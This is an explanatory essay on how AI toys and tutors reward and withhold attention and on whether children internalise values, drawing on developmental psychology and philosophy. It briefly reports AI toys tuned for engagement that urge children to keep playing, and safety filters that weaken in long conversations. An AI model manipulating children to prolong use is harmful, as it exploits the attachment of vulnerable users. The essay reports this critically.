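# How AI toys and tutors shape children's moral habits and values

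## How a toy or tutor can reward and withhold

An AI companion is a toy, robot, app or tutor, such as a stuffed animal with a chatbot inside, that converses with a child and that its maker presents as a friend, playmate or teacher. Because these machines respond to what a child says, and sometimes to what a child does, they can respond warmly to some behaviour and coldly, or not at all, to the rest. A tutoring app already does this when it plays a fanfare after a correct answer and a flat "try again" after a wrong one. Parents and teachers do it too, but they improvise, and they know the child. A company decides its product's responses in advance, or leaves them to a trained program, and sells the product to thousands of families.

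Take an invented case. A five-year-old girl owns a talking bear with a microphone, a speaker and a motion sensor. When she gives her little brother a turn with the crayons, the bear tells her that this was kind. When she calls the bear stupid, or hits it, the bear goes quiet for a while and then picks up where it left off. The rule that links what she does to how the bear responds is its reward policy. Written out, it might look like this:

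| What the girl does | How the bear responds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a toy or gives her brother a turn | Praises her by name and tells a story | One sentence of praise, three minutes of story |
| Chats or plays | Answers | As long as she goes on |
| Insults the bear or her brother | Falls silent | Two minutes |
| Hits or throws the bear | Falls silent | Five minutes |
| Says sorry during a silence | Stays silent | Until the time is up |

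### The vocabulary of reward

Psychologists have exact terms for arrangements like this one, taken from the study of operant conditioning, a form of learning in which the consequences of an act change how often it recurs. B. F. Skinner developed this field from the 1930s onwards through experiments with rats and pigeons. The terms describe effects on behaviour and leave out what the learner thinks or cares about.

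Reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. When a toy bear praises a girl for sharing, the praise is reinforcement only if it makes her share more often, however warm the designer meant it to be.

Punishment by removal takes away something the child was enjoying because of something she did, and so makes her do it less often. The bear's designer intends its silences to work this way. Stopping play or talk for a time because of something the child did is called withholding interaction, and parents know a version of it as time-out. Whether it is a punishment again depends on its effect. A child who finds it funny that a rude word can switch off a bear will be rude more often, so for her the silence is a reinforcer.

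Extinction is the decline of a behaviour once the reward that kept it up stops coming. It is easy to confuse with removal, since the child ends up with less in both cases. Suppose an earlier version of the bear giggled at insults, and the girl insulted it to hear the giggle. A new version that carries on with its story as though she had said nothing puts the insults on extinction, because only the giggle is gone. Breaking off the story for two minutes would be removal, since the bear would be taking away a pleasure that had nothing to do with the insult. Good behaviour can also undergo extinction, so sharing may decline if a software update drops the praise for it.

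The last row of the table is meant to prevent a side effect. If an apology ended the silence at once, the relief would reinforce apologising, and the girl might come to say "sorry" just to end the silence.

A response is contingent on a behaviour when it comes only if that behaviour occurs. Real machines manage this roughly at best, so psychologists often express contingency as a difference between two probabilities:

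ΔP = P(praise | sharing) − P(praise | no sharing)

Suppose the bear praises the girl eight times in ten when she shares, and one time in ten in comparable moments when she doesn't. ΔP, the difference between the two rates, is then 0.7, and she can learn a good deal from the praise about what earned it. If another bear praises her nine times in ten whatever she does, ΔP is zero. The second bear is warmer, but its praise gives her no reason to share. Its warmth does, however, depend on her talking to it.

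The policy is also limited to rewarding what the machine detects. A motion sensor can detect a blow reasonably well, but a microphone picks up "you can have a turn" and misses the crayon changing hands, so in practice the bear rewards children for saying they share. It may also praise the wrong child. Spichak (2026) reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 children and their parents play with a talking toy called Gabbo, which could not always tell parent from child.

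A schedule of reinforcement is the rule for which instances of a behaviour earn the reward. The bear could praise every act of sharing (a continuous schedule), every third act (a fixed ratio), an average of one act in three at unpredictable points (a variable ratio), or the first act after ten minutes have passed (a fixed interval). Continuous reward usually teaches fastest, but the behaviour also fades soonest when the reward stops. The usual explanation is that the first unpraised act already breaks the pattern, whereas a child on a variable ratio is used to going five acts without praise and keeps going, as gamblers do at slot machines. A toy can end up on an irregular schedule by accident, for example when a bear mishears half of what happens in the room and so praises unpredictably.

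### Why a machine's attention can be a reward

A few words from a stuffed bear can reward a child partly because of her experience with people. Since she was born, their attention has come just before food, comfort, help and play, so its signs have become rewarding in themselves. These signs include her name, a warm voice and an answer that fits what she has just said, and a machine can reproduce them. Testers at Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and technology, describe toys that use the child's name, remember conversations and personalise their replies (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026). The bear also tells stories and plays games, which stop when it goes quiet. That would matter even to a child who is certain that the bear is a machine, so the reward does not depend entirely on what children believe about robot minds.

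AIBO, a robot dog that long predates today's chatbots, drew social and reciprocal responses from children, according to *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026), a study of how young children imagine and test AI toys. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) found that children approached current AI toys with curiosity and treated them as social beings. In CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), Avo Makdessian, who directs an association of early-childhood agencies in California, warns that a child who depends on a companion may feel neglected if it suddenly stops responding.

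That last point is a professional's expectation, and the observations of play do not measure how strong the reward is. To measure it, a researcher would have to have the toy praise one behaviour, then stop the praise, and count how often the child does it in each period. Much of the warmth in a first session may come from curiosity about a new object.

### Where a reward policy comes from

A toy can have a reward policy without anyone having drawn up a table.

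In the simplest case, a designer writes the rules. For example, a toy bear might mute its speaker for five minutes whenever a blow pushes its motion sensor past a threshold. Such a rule applies the same way every time, and a parent could read it if the company published it. But it covers only what the designer foresaw. If the bear also goes silent whenever it hears a forbidden word, it will do so when a girl calls it stupid, but also when she tells it in tears that a boy at school called her stupid and she wants comfort.

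Many newer toys run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, and that its developers have trained further by favouring the replies that graders preferred. A bear built on such a model may praise sharing even if nobody at the toy company thought about sharing, because the model tends to respond to reports of kindness with approval. The toy's policy on praise and reproof is then a tendency of the model, which shifts with the child's phrasing and can weaken as a conversation goes on. When the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, the safety filters of two of them became less reliable in longer conversations, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). If praise and reproof drift in the same way, an insult that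 gets a gentle correction in the second minute may get a joke in the fortieth. A language model produces a reply when the surrounding software passes it something to reply to, and it doesn't track time between replies, so a five-minute silence needs a rule in that software.

Designers often mix the two methods by giving the model standing instructions in ordinary language, such as "praise the child for sharing". The company writes the rule, but the model's training determines how the toy applies it. This makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a given response comes from the instructions or the training. Spichak describes Miiloo toys, which run on the Chinese model DeepSeek and reprimand children who ask why Xi Jinping looks like Winnie the Pooh. The toy company may have written an instruction to do this, or the model may have acquired the tendency in training.

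A company can also tune the system for engagement, meaning how long the child plays and how reliably she comes back. It might send two versions of the bear to different households and keep the one with the longer sessions, or train the model on session length directly. Either method favors replies that keep children talking, so the bear reinforces talking to it, without anyone choosing to reward sharing or politeness. Such tuning would soon change the table above. The row with two minutes of silence would probably go, because silence reduces use, unless silences turned out to make children more eager to come back. A new row would have the bear offer one more story when the girl says goodnight.

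Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told CapRadio that AI toys are "designed for engagement". The organisation's risk assessment describes a commercial motive, since some toys cap free use at 30 hours a month and a child's attachment gives the family a reason to pay. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* cites independent evaluations in which toys sometimes urged children to keep playing. These judgements all come from outside the companies, and they fit a talkative language model that nobody tuned to increase playing time about as well as they fit a system that was tuned that way.

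### Products, buyers and the missing research

Toys that hold some kind of conversation existed before the current models. According to *If My Toy Could Talk*, Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino let children speak to a character, and generative AI has added open-ended dialogue that adapts to what the child says. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, describes the toys that Common Sense Media tested for its January 2026 assessment: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a robot. Shops in China also sell building-block robots that teach coding, as well as storytelling toys that make up tales on request, according to Xinhua's *AI breathes more emotional value into time-honored toy industry* (2026).

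Estimates of the market are rough. Spichak gives 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025, 10 million of them designed for education. The technology news site IT之家, in *消息称“AI玩具”赛道火热* (2026), puts sales in China alone at 29 billion yuan in 2025 and expects 34.2 billion in 2026, citing the industry ministry. The two 2025 figures are hard to reconcile. At the exchange rate that Xinhua uses, 29 billion yuan is about 4.3 billion dollars, so even if all 22 million toys had been sold in China, the average price would have been nearly 200 dollars. The two estimates probably use different definitions of "AI toy", but both indicate that the market is already large.

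The best evidence on buyers comes from *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), Michael Robb and Supreet Mann's report for Common Sense Media on a survey of 1,004 US parents of children aged 0 to 8. The polling firm SSRS carried out the survey in the first week of December 2025. Nearly half the parents (49%) had bought an AI toy or were considering one, but Klein notes that only 15% had bought one and another 10% definitely planned to. Robb and Mann found that ownership was higher among parents of children aged 5 to 8 (19%) than among parents of younger children (12%). Interest in a future purchase was highest in households with incomes under $50,000. AI learning apps, the closest thing to a tutor in the survey, had more regular users than AI toys. The apps were used at least daily by 16% of children and weekly by another 21%, compared with 12% and 15% for the toys.

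Robb and Mann also asked parents what an AI toy ought to do. Helping the child learn came first, with 70% calling it extremely or very important. Encouraging positive behaviour or manners came second at 62%, ahead of practice in conversation and social skills (51%) and companionship (22%). A bear that rewards sharing is therefore close to what most parents say matters. But the 62% includes parents who don't intend to buy such a toy, and it measures how important parents find the goal, not whether they trust a machine with it. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), from BSI, the UK's national standards body, reports a survey of 1,000 British parents of children up to 16. In it, 70% feared that AI would praise or criticise behaviour without understanding whether it was appropriate or safe. The bear that praises talk of sharing but goes silent on the crying girl illustrates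 that concern.

Little research has addressed this question. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* searched four databases for studies of generative AI toys designed for children of five and under, and only seven of the 346 results qualified. Spichak, who reports the same count from the Cambridge team, adds that all seven appeared between 2019 and 2022, before large language models spread, and that only one of the toys studied is on the market. The Cambridge team began to fill this gap by watching 14 children play with Gabbo, but those sessions cannot show what habits remain a year later. In October 2026, *If My Toy Could Talk* still described empirical work on children's actual interactions with these toys as limited. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from related research, such as experiments with laboratory robots and decades of studies on how adults' rewards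 and praise affect children.

Suppose the girl now gives her brother more turns with the crayons. In operant terms the bear has succeeded completely, because she shares more often, but that doesn't show what else she has learned. She may have formed a habit that appears only when the bear is in the room. She may have learned that being kind gets her stories. Or she may have come to care whether her brother gets a turn, and would go on sharing without the bear.

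## What counts as taking on a value

Besides a response tied to the bear, a lesson about what earns stories, or care for her brother, the girl might have acquired a general habit of sharing, which she follows in many places without thinking about what it gets her. *Fear and the internalization of external regulation*, a 2026 study of mask-wearing, describes habit as behaviour that cues trigger without any thought of outcomes. Or she may hold a rule out of fear or a need for approval, so that keeping the best crayon makes her feel like a bad girl. The lesson about stories is part of a broader knowledge of what others expect, which she can use when it suits her. Of these five possibilities, only care for her brother is a value held for reasons.

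The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as beliefs, bound up with emotion, that serve as standards for judging conduct and apply beyond any particular act or situation (summarized in Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025, *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*). This definition excludes the response tied to the bear. It doesn't obviously exclude the rule held from fear, which can apply just as widely. The girl's reason for acting distinguishes that rule from a value.

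Psychologists often divide this range into compliance and internalisation. Compliance is doing what is wanted while the reward, penalty or watcher is present. Internalisation is coming to hold a standard as one's own, so that it guides conduct without outside pressure. The distinction is useful, but a girl who shares because she dreads being bad can count as having internalised a standard, and few parents would say they were hoping for that.

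### Five tests for the bear's child

*Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* notes that the intention behind a child's compliance can be hard to judge, so a researcher needs situations in which the five possibilities would lead to different responses. The researcher could stop the bear's praise and stories for a month, film the girl alone with her brother, put out only one gold crayon when both children want it, invite a cousin she has never met to play, and ask her why she shares. The table lists predictions for a child who had acquired only one of the five things, though nobody has run this experiment with the bear.

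| What she has acquired | Rewards stop | Nobody is watching | Sharing costs her the gold crayon | A new child comes | Her reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response tied to the bear | Sharing fades | Shares if the bear is there | Probably keeps it | Shares if the bear is there | None, or "Bear tells a story" |
| A general habit | Goes on for a while | Shares | Hesitates | Shares in familiar situations | "I always do" |
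| Knowledge of what others expect | Shares if something else is in it for her | Stops | Keeps it unless an adult's approval is worth more | Shares once she knows the house rules | "You're supposed to" |
| A rule held from fear or need of approval | Goes on | Shares, uneasily | Gives it up and minds | Shares | "I'd be bad if I didn't" |
| A value held for reasons | Goes on | Shares | Often gives it up, or proposes turns | Shares, and finds out what the cousin wants | "He wants to draw too" |

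The bottom two rows differ mainly in the last column, which is the easiest to fake. A five-year-old can say "because it makes him happy" if a talking bear has told her so many times. Follow-up questions help a little. A girl who cares about her brother can easily say what she would do if he didn't want the crayon, while one who has only learned the sentence may say she would give it to him anyway. The gold crayon tests self-control as well as motive, so a child who cares about her brother may still fail to give it up.

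Researchers use rougher versions of these tests. In *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, mothers rated whether their children followed rules with no adult present, admitted wrongdoing and tried to make amends. Mothers have to infer how their children behave with no adult present, since they aren't there to see it. *Social-emotional need satisfaction, prosocial motivation, and students' positive behavioral and well-being outcomes* uses a questionnaire for school students that lists separate motives for kindness, including "because I risk getting in trouble if I don't" and "because I believe this is important to do".

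### How early children have moral reasons

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied children's moral reasoning by telling them pairs of stories. In the best-known pair, one boy opens a door and breaks fifteen cups that he couldn't have known were behind it, and another breaks one cup while sneaking some jam. Younger children tended to call the first boy naughtier, while older ones paid more attention to what each boy was trying to do. Piaget concluded in 1932 that young children treat rules as facts that adults lay down. He thought they grow out of this largely by settling disputes with other children, where neither side can simply give orders.

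Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended the idea from the late 1950s by giving moral dilemmas to older children and, later, adults. In one, they had to decide whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Kohlberg scored their reasoning, regardless of the answer they chose. He ranked arguments based on punishment lowest, followed by those based on exchange (I'll help you if you help me), then approval and social order, and finally principle.

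A toy bear that rewards a girl with stories for sharing teaches her to share in exchange for something. That reasoning belongs to an early stage in Kohlberg's theory, though it is not unusual at five. Neither Kohlberg nor Piaget would expect her to advance by collecting more stories, since both regarded compliance as unrelated to internalisation, as Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001) point out in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*. On Piaget's account, children learn from squabbles such as one over crayons, so a bear that prevents squabbles by rewarding one of the children might take away some of that practice.

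Elliot Turiel disputed the starting point. From the 1970s he and his collaborators asked young children about typical moral wrongs, such as one child hitting another, and about breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. The children reacted very differently to the two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* summarises more than 100 studies that support some version of this finding. Three-year-olds call hitting wrong even when a teacher or parent permits it, and give reasons such as "because it hurts". But they think it's fine to call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. Their behaviour fits what they say. In one experiment described in *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds protested when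 a puppet tried to opt out of a moral rule, but not when it tried to opt out of a conventional one.

This suggests also asking the girl whether it would be all right to snatch the crayons if the bear said so. If she says no, because her brother would cry, then her judgement doesn't rest on the bear's authority, and the bear may not have taught it to her at all. Turiel's work also makes the bear's reward policy look odd, because the policy treats insults to the bear and insults to the brother alike. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* reports that children begin to grasp between about three and five that words alone can hurt someone, so the girl can probably see an insult to her brother as a wrong done to him. It is less clear whether she sees an insult to the bear that way. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, a 2026 study of preschoolers, found that they judged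 humans and robots alike on matters of convention. In the moral scenarios, they thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, but made no such distinction between well-behaved ones. The researchers treat this contrast between the two domains as only suggestive, because the direct comparison was not statistically significant. If it holds, a child may think of rudeness to the bear as bad manners and rudeness to her brother as harm, while the bear's responses teach her that they are the same offence.

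Piaget and Turiel conflict less than it seems, because their questions differ in difficulty. Children must weigh damage against intention in the story of the fifteen cups broken by accident, and a life against the law in the story of the stolen drug, whereas one child hitting another without cause is an easy case. But age still matters. *Moral Reasoning about Aggressive Behavior in Relation to Type of Aggression* describes a Californian study of children aged six, eight and ten in which the younger ones appealed to authority more often. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, raises a philosophical objection to Turiel, arguing that moral judgement may not be a distinctive kind of judgement. The test for the girl can still work if that is true, since "because it hurts" concerns her brother either way.

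### What the child hears when an adult steps in

A three-year-old may already know that hitting hurts, but what makes her act on that knowledge? Martin Hoffman, an American psychologist, looked for the answer in how parents discipline. He distinguished three methods. Power assertion means using force, threats or the removal of privileges. Love withdrawal means showing coldness or disappointment until the child behaves. Induction means explaining the effect on the victim, for example by saying "He's crying because you tore his picture."

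*The Role of Parents in the Socialization of Children* (Maccoby, 1992), a history of the field, describes a 1975 study in which Hoffman assessed school-age children's moral reasoning and collected reports from teachers and classmates on how responsible they were. Love withdrawal did not predict internalised morality, although psychoanalytic theory implied that it should produce a conscience. The children who showed internalised morality were most often those whose parents kept reminding them how their actions affected others. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and a colleague found a similar pattern in 1979 among children as young as two, who were more likely to comfort someone in distress if their mothers stressed the effects of wrongdoing on others. Maccoby reports that power assertion often gets immediate obedience, but that children are more likely to obey out of their parents'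 sight if the parents have used induction (pointing out effects on others) and credited them with kind motives.

These are correlations, and as Maccoby points out, a correlation between what a parent does and what a child does can't show which influences the other. Considerate children are easier to reason with than wild ones, so their parents may reason with them more. Still, the finding suggests a specific change to the bear. Instead of telling the girl "That was kind," it could draw her attention to her brother by saying "Your brother has been waiting for the red one." A language model could produce either sentence just as easily. But the bear can't detect whether he has been waiting, and if it is wrong, the girl can see that the reason is false. The bear's silences give her no explanation. Depending on how she interprets them, they are power assertion (the story has stopped) or love withdrawal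 (the bear doesn't like me anymore).

In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, Grusec and Goodnow (1994) proposed a model centred on how a child receives a parent's message. The child must perceive the message accurately and then accept it. She is more likely to accept it when the parent's action seems appropriate, when she has some motive to take the parent's side, and when the value feels like something she thought of herself.

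The bear makes it hard for a child both to understand its message and to accept it. A girl who calls her brother stupid, drops a crayon and then hears the story stop has to work out which event stopped it, or whether the battery died. If the microphone misheard her, no misbehavior explains the silence. Even if she understands the message, she may not respect the bear enough to accept it. The bear was also silent when she came in crying about the boy at school, which could easily convince her that its silences are unfair. And a reward of three minutes of story makes it harder for her to believe that sharing was her own idea.

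Grazyna Kochanska, a developmental psychologist at the University of Iowa, objected in *Beyond Cognition* (1994) that the model best suits middle childhood and adolescence, because it concentrates on how children process information. She called for more attention to early emotional reactions and the emerging sense of self. Grusec and Goodnow replied in *Summing-Up and Looking to the Future* that the model does apply to preschoolers and gives feeling as much weight as thought. The girl, at five, is near the disputed age boundary. She can surely wonder whether the bear is being fair, but the exchange doesn't settle whether that thought or how frightened she was decides what she takes on.

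### Willing and grudging compliance

Kochanska looked for internalisation in very young children's behaviour rather than interviewing them. Kochanska and colleagues followed 108 children, observing them at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. In the "do" task, a mother asked her child to clear up many toys from the floor. In the "don't" task, she forbade the child to touch some very attractive toys on a low shelf. Coders scored the sessions in 30-second segments. They counted compliance as committed when the child moved from one pile to the next without prompting, or looked at the shelf, said something like "no touch" and turned away. They counted it as situational when the child tidied only as long as the mother kept at it, or let go of a forbidden toy but soon drifted back. The researchers also observed the children when they were alone, to see whether they would keep tidying for five minutes at the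 older ages and leave the shelf alone for eight minutes at all four ages.

Committed compliance predicted what children did alone, but situational compliance did not. At 45 months, committed compliance correlated with tidying alone at 0.43, compared with −0.04 for situational compliance. The link with committed compliance remained after the researchers controlled for how forcefully mothers used their power. Children who complied grudgingly across the four ages did rather worse than others when left alone with the forbidden toys. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience*, Kochanska and Aksan also found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalisation at preschool age, while situational compliance didn't.

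In the bear's case, how a child shares is therefore more informative than how much she shares. A girl who hands over a crayon, checks the bear and takes the crayon back when the story ends is showing situational compliance, and Kochanska would expect little of it to last. The results also suggest that teaching children to share and teaching them not to hit are separate tasks. Eager tidying and leaving the shelf alone did not predict each other, and leaving the shelf alone, the "don't" task, was much easier: by 45 months children showed committed compliance in 85% of its scored segments, against around 30% for tidying. Not hitting is a "don't" and giving up a crayon is closer to a "do", so a company could teach a child not to hit its bear without making her more generous.

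The study is limited because it used only one task of each kind, and the mothers were nearly all white and all lived in eastern Iowa. Nobody paid the children for tidying, so the results don't show which sort of compliance a paid child would display. More fearful children also showed more committed compliance with the forbidden toys, with a correlation of 0.38 when the researchers measured both at 22 months. Some of the children who stayed away from the shelf when alone may therefore have been scared of it, and eight minutes of good behaviour doesn't show whether a child was afraid or had accepted the rule.

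*From compliance to self‐regulation*, a larger study using data on 1,364 American children, instead describes development as running from situational compliance to committed compliance and then to self-regulation. If that is right, the girl's sharing for stories might be an early step towards sharing for her brother's sake. Kochanska's averages are consistent with this sequence. In the "don't" task, situational compliance fell from 9% of segments to 4% while committed compliance rose, as would happen if children moved from one to the other. But the individual differences count against it, since children who showed more situational compliance gained no advantage later.

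### From outside pressure to endorsement

Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory deals directly with the fearful child at the shelf, because it sorts motives by where the pressure comes from. Ryan and Deci (2019), in *Brick by Brick*, set out four forms of regulation for things people don't do purely for enjoyment:

- External regulation: she shares for the story, or to avoid the silence.
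- Introjected regulation: the pressure has moved inside, and she shares because she would feel guilty or worthless otherwise.
- Identified regulation: she accepts that taking turns is worth doing.
- Integrated regulation: that acceptance fits with the other things she cares about, such as fairness in games and in the queue for the slide.

Ryan and Deci write that external regulation can be powerful but lasts and transfers poorly, because it depends on the controls staying in place. Introjection lasts longer but is also fragile, especially after setbacks. The theory holds that people tend to move towards the last two forms when those around them support three needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence, and relatedness (feeling close to others). It also covers children. Ryan and Deci cite a study in which mothers' support for autonomy predicted how far two-year-olds internalised rules.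 Full integration, though, is probably a lot to expect of a five-year-old.

Under this theory, the bear as designed is unlikely to teach the girl to value sharing. Rewarding her with stories should produce external regulation, which fades when the stories stop. The bear's silences put her wish for company in conflict with her wish to decide for herself, and Ryan and Deci expect introjection in children whose parents use affection this way. A bear that gave a reason for sharing and acknowledged that the gold crayon is hard to give up should do better.

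Kochanska's measure counts a child who leaves the shelf alone because she would feel wicked touching it as having internalised the rule, but for Ryan and Deci she is only halfway there. The available measures support roughly this distinction, though in fewer than four steps. In the kindness questionnaire, enjoying kindness and believing it important were so closely related that the researchers merged the two. Fear of trouble and feeling like a bad person were only moderately related, and stayed separate.

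### The behaviourist reply

A behaviourist can accept all of these findings and still deny that a value lies behind the girl's behaviour. According to Maccoby, behaviourists saw growing up as building a repertoire of habitual responses, each with some probability of occurring under given conditions. On that view, the five tests all measure how strong a response is and how far it has spread. If the girl shares after the stories end, the response resists extinction, as responses do when they have been rewarded irregularly. If she shares when nobody is watching, the watcher never became part of the cue. The test with the cousin measures generalisation to new people. The reason she gives is also behaviour, which adults have rewarded with smiles. "Value" is then just a name for a pattern that has generalised very widely. Albert Bandura, whose experiments did much to damage simple reinforcement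 theory, also dropped the word "internalisation" because he thought it carried too many surplus meanings.

The behaviourist reply is partly right, since nobody has observed a child's values except through what the child says and does. But a pattern of behaviour has to generalise along some feature, and the reply doesn't specify which. Suppose a girl's little brother wants the scissors, or a biscuit containing nuts that will make him ill. A girl with a very general habit of sharing would hand them over, but one who cares about him would not. The behaviourist can answer that the caring girl's behaviour is controlled by her brother's welfare and not by the word "share". Both sides are then describing the same girl, and they disagree only about whether rewards alone would have made her that way.

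Maccoby's history describes several findings that count against reinforcement theory. Children acquire the grammar of their language largely without parental reinforcement, as Noam Chomsky argued against Skinner in 1959. Bandura showed in the 1960s that they pick up new behaviour by watching others, with no reward and no practice. Attachment research was particularly hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that a baby will cry more if a parent answers every cry. Babies with responsive parents cried less and went off to explore. Gerald Patterson's group observed families of aggressive boys moment by moment, expecting to find that the parents rewarded aggression, but found that they did so no more often than parents in other families. Toddlers' early attempts to comfort others raised the same doubt, as did experiments in which children lost interest in an activity after being rewarded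 for it.

Maccoby cautions that weak results did not disprove the theory. An earlier study of nearly 400 families had found so few links between child-rearing and personality that its investigators published almost nothing on them. Patterson's therapists also improved some boys' behaviour by getting parents to apply firm, predictable rules. So consequences do change what children do, but the claim that they explain most of what children become failed. The finding about babies is the most relevant to the bear, because the babies seem to have learned what sort of person was looking after them. The girl may likewise be learning what sort of thing the bear is, which its designer does not measure by counting crayons.

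### Aristotle on habit, and whether a robot can help

Aristotle agrees with the behaviourist that virtue begins in habit. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He then asks how anyone can do just acts without already being just, and answers by comparing virtue to literacy. A child can write a word correctly before she can spell, because someone tells her which letters to put down. To act justly in the full sense, a person must know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and do so from a settled character. Aristotle says one sign of such a character is taking pleasure in the act, as a generous person does in giving.

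The girl who shares to get a story has done the right thing. Aristotle wouldn't fault her for being prompted by the story, since everyone starts with some sort of guidance. He would want to know whether she is coming to enjoy giving or only the stories.

Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022), in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development*, ask whether a robot can play a part in this training. They concede that no robot can be a friend in Aristotle's best sense, which requires good people who wish each other well for their own sake. A robot is not a moral agent and cannot deserve praise or blame. Most philosophers in the debate agree, though a few, such as John Danaher, are more open to robot friends.

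Their next premise is that children aren't full moral agents either, because they lack what Aristotle calls deliberate choice. They use it to answer an objection from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow argues that kicking a robot dog shows a cruel character, but being kind to one shows no virtue, because nobody benefits and a person with practical wisdom would know that. Constantinescu and colleagues accept this for adults, but reply that a child who is kind to a robot is still acquiring practical wisdom and shouldn't be judged as though she had failed to use it. This defends the child from criticism but doesn't yet show that practising kindness on something that can't benefit makes her better at kindness.

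For that they turn to the lesser friendships, based on pleasure or usefulness. Aristotle thought that these were all the young could manage, and also said that friendship keeps the young from error. But his lesser friends were human, and could be hurt, bored or cross. The philosopher Shannon Vallor holds that moral skill needs good models, a social setting that supports the practice, and constant feedback that lets people learn from failure, along with basic moral motivation and the necessary mental and emotional resources. A robot is a poor source of the first three. A girl gets practice in patience when her little brother takes ages to choose a colour, but not when a bear answers within seconds. Unlike most robots, the bear does at least respond to bad treatment, by going silent for five minutes after a blow, but she learns nothing from this fixed penalty about what being hit is like.

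The last and most important premise is an analogy with the imaginary friends and stuffed animals that children already practise on. In a 2004 study that Constantinescu and colleagues cite, 65% of seven-year-olds had had an imaginary companion at some point. Such children tend to be better at reasoning about other minds, although the companion may be a result of that ability and not its cause. Constantinescu and colleagues argue that playing at friendship with a robot exercises the same moral imagination. They acknowledge that a robot comes with built-in responses, and expect its limits to become obvious before a child is too absorbed. That was a reasonable expectation in 2022, but chatbots with open-ended replies have weakened it. A deeper difference is that a child with an imaginary friend makes up both sides of the conversation and decides what pleases the friend, whereas a company or a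 trained model determines these things for the AI bear.

Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that robots can help children develop virtues, but only under certain conditions, and more directly with intellectual virtues such as curiosity and reasoning than with ethical ones. They say designers should not make the robot return affection as if it were a true friend. The robot should be able to tell the child what it is and what it can't do. Children and parents should help design it, and adults must be responsible for any harm. They admit that long-term studies are lacking and that much of the enthusiasm in existing studies may be due to novelty. A bear that acts hurt when insulted would break the first condition, so their argument supports a plainer toy than many companies would want to sell.

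But their argument is about kindness to robots, and the girl's sharing is kindness to her brother. Sparrow's objection doesn't apply, because a real boy gets the crayon. Here the bear acts more as a coach than a friend, and Aristotle did not object to coaching. He thought lawmakers make citizens good by training their habits. The praise for sharing is therefore easier to defend on Aristotelian grounds than the silence after an insult, which trains courtesy towards an object. But to coach her well, the bear has to direct the girl's attention to her brother. An observer could get some idea of how the training is going by noting whether she looks at him or at the bear after handing over the crayon.

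## What rewards and praise do to helping and sharing

Rewarding children for generosity can make them more generous. Rushton and Teachman showed this in 1978 with boys of primary-school age. The boys watched an adult give some winnings from a bowling game to an orphan called Bobby, then won tokens in the game themselves. When a boy gave tokens too, the adult either approved ("good for you") or told him it was silly to give them away. The boys who heard approval went on to give more than those who were told it was silly. The gap was still there when they played again two weeks later, but it did not appear in a different task, so the boys may have learned only what to do with tokens in that game.

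Promises of praise or stickers also lead younger children to help more. Hao and Du (2021), in *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, asked 477 Chinese children aged three to five to sort coloured cards so that a child in hospital could play a game with them. Each child had two minutes alone with the cards and could play with toys instead. Some were told that teachers praise children who help, and others were promised stickers. Both groups sorted more cards than children who were told only that they could help.

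The experimenter offered another group nothing in return but told them that the sick child was very miserable, and this worked better than promising praise. It accounted for about 40% of the variation in sorting that age didn't explain, compared with 15% for promised praise. Telling the children how the sick child felt is a short version of what Hoffman called induction.

Hao and Du counted the cards while the children still expected praise or stickers, so they measured compliance. To find out what lasting effect a reward has, researchers have to stop giving it and then compare the children with others who never received it.

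### After the rewards stop

In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens and promised some of them a "good player" certificate for doing it. A week or two later, the children could use the pens again, with no reward offered. Those who had drawn for the certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as those who had never received one. Children who had received the same certificate as a surprise drew as much as before. When a reward makes people less willing to do something for its own sake, psychologists call it the overjustification effect.

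Rewards might affect helping differently from a hobby such as drawing. Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested children who had had little time to learn that helping brings rewards. An adult at a desk repeatedly dropped objects, such as a pen or a paper ball, and tried unsuccessfully to reach them. With a third of the children, she held out a toy cube as she reached and traded it for the object, saying "For this, you get a cube." The children had a reason to want the cubes, because they had already tried a machine that jingled when a cube was dropped into it. She thanked another third by name and told them that what they had done was really nice. With the rest, she took the object and went on working without a word.

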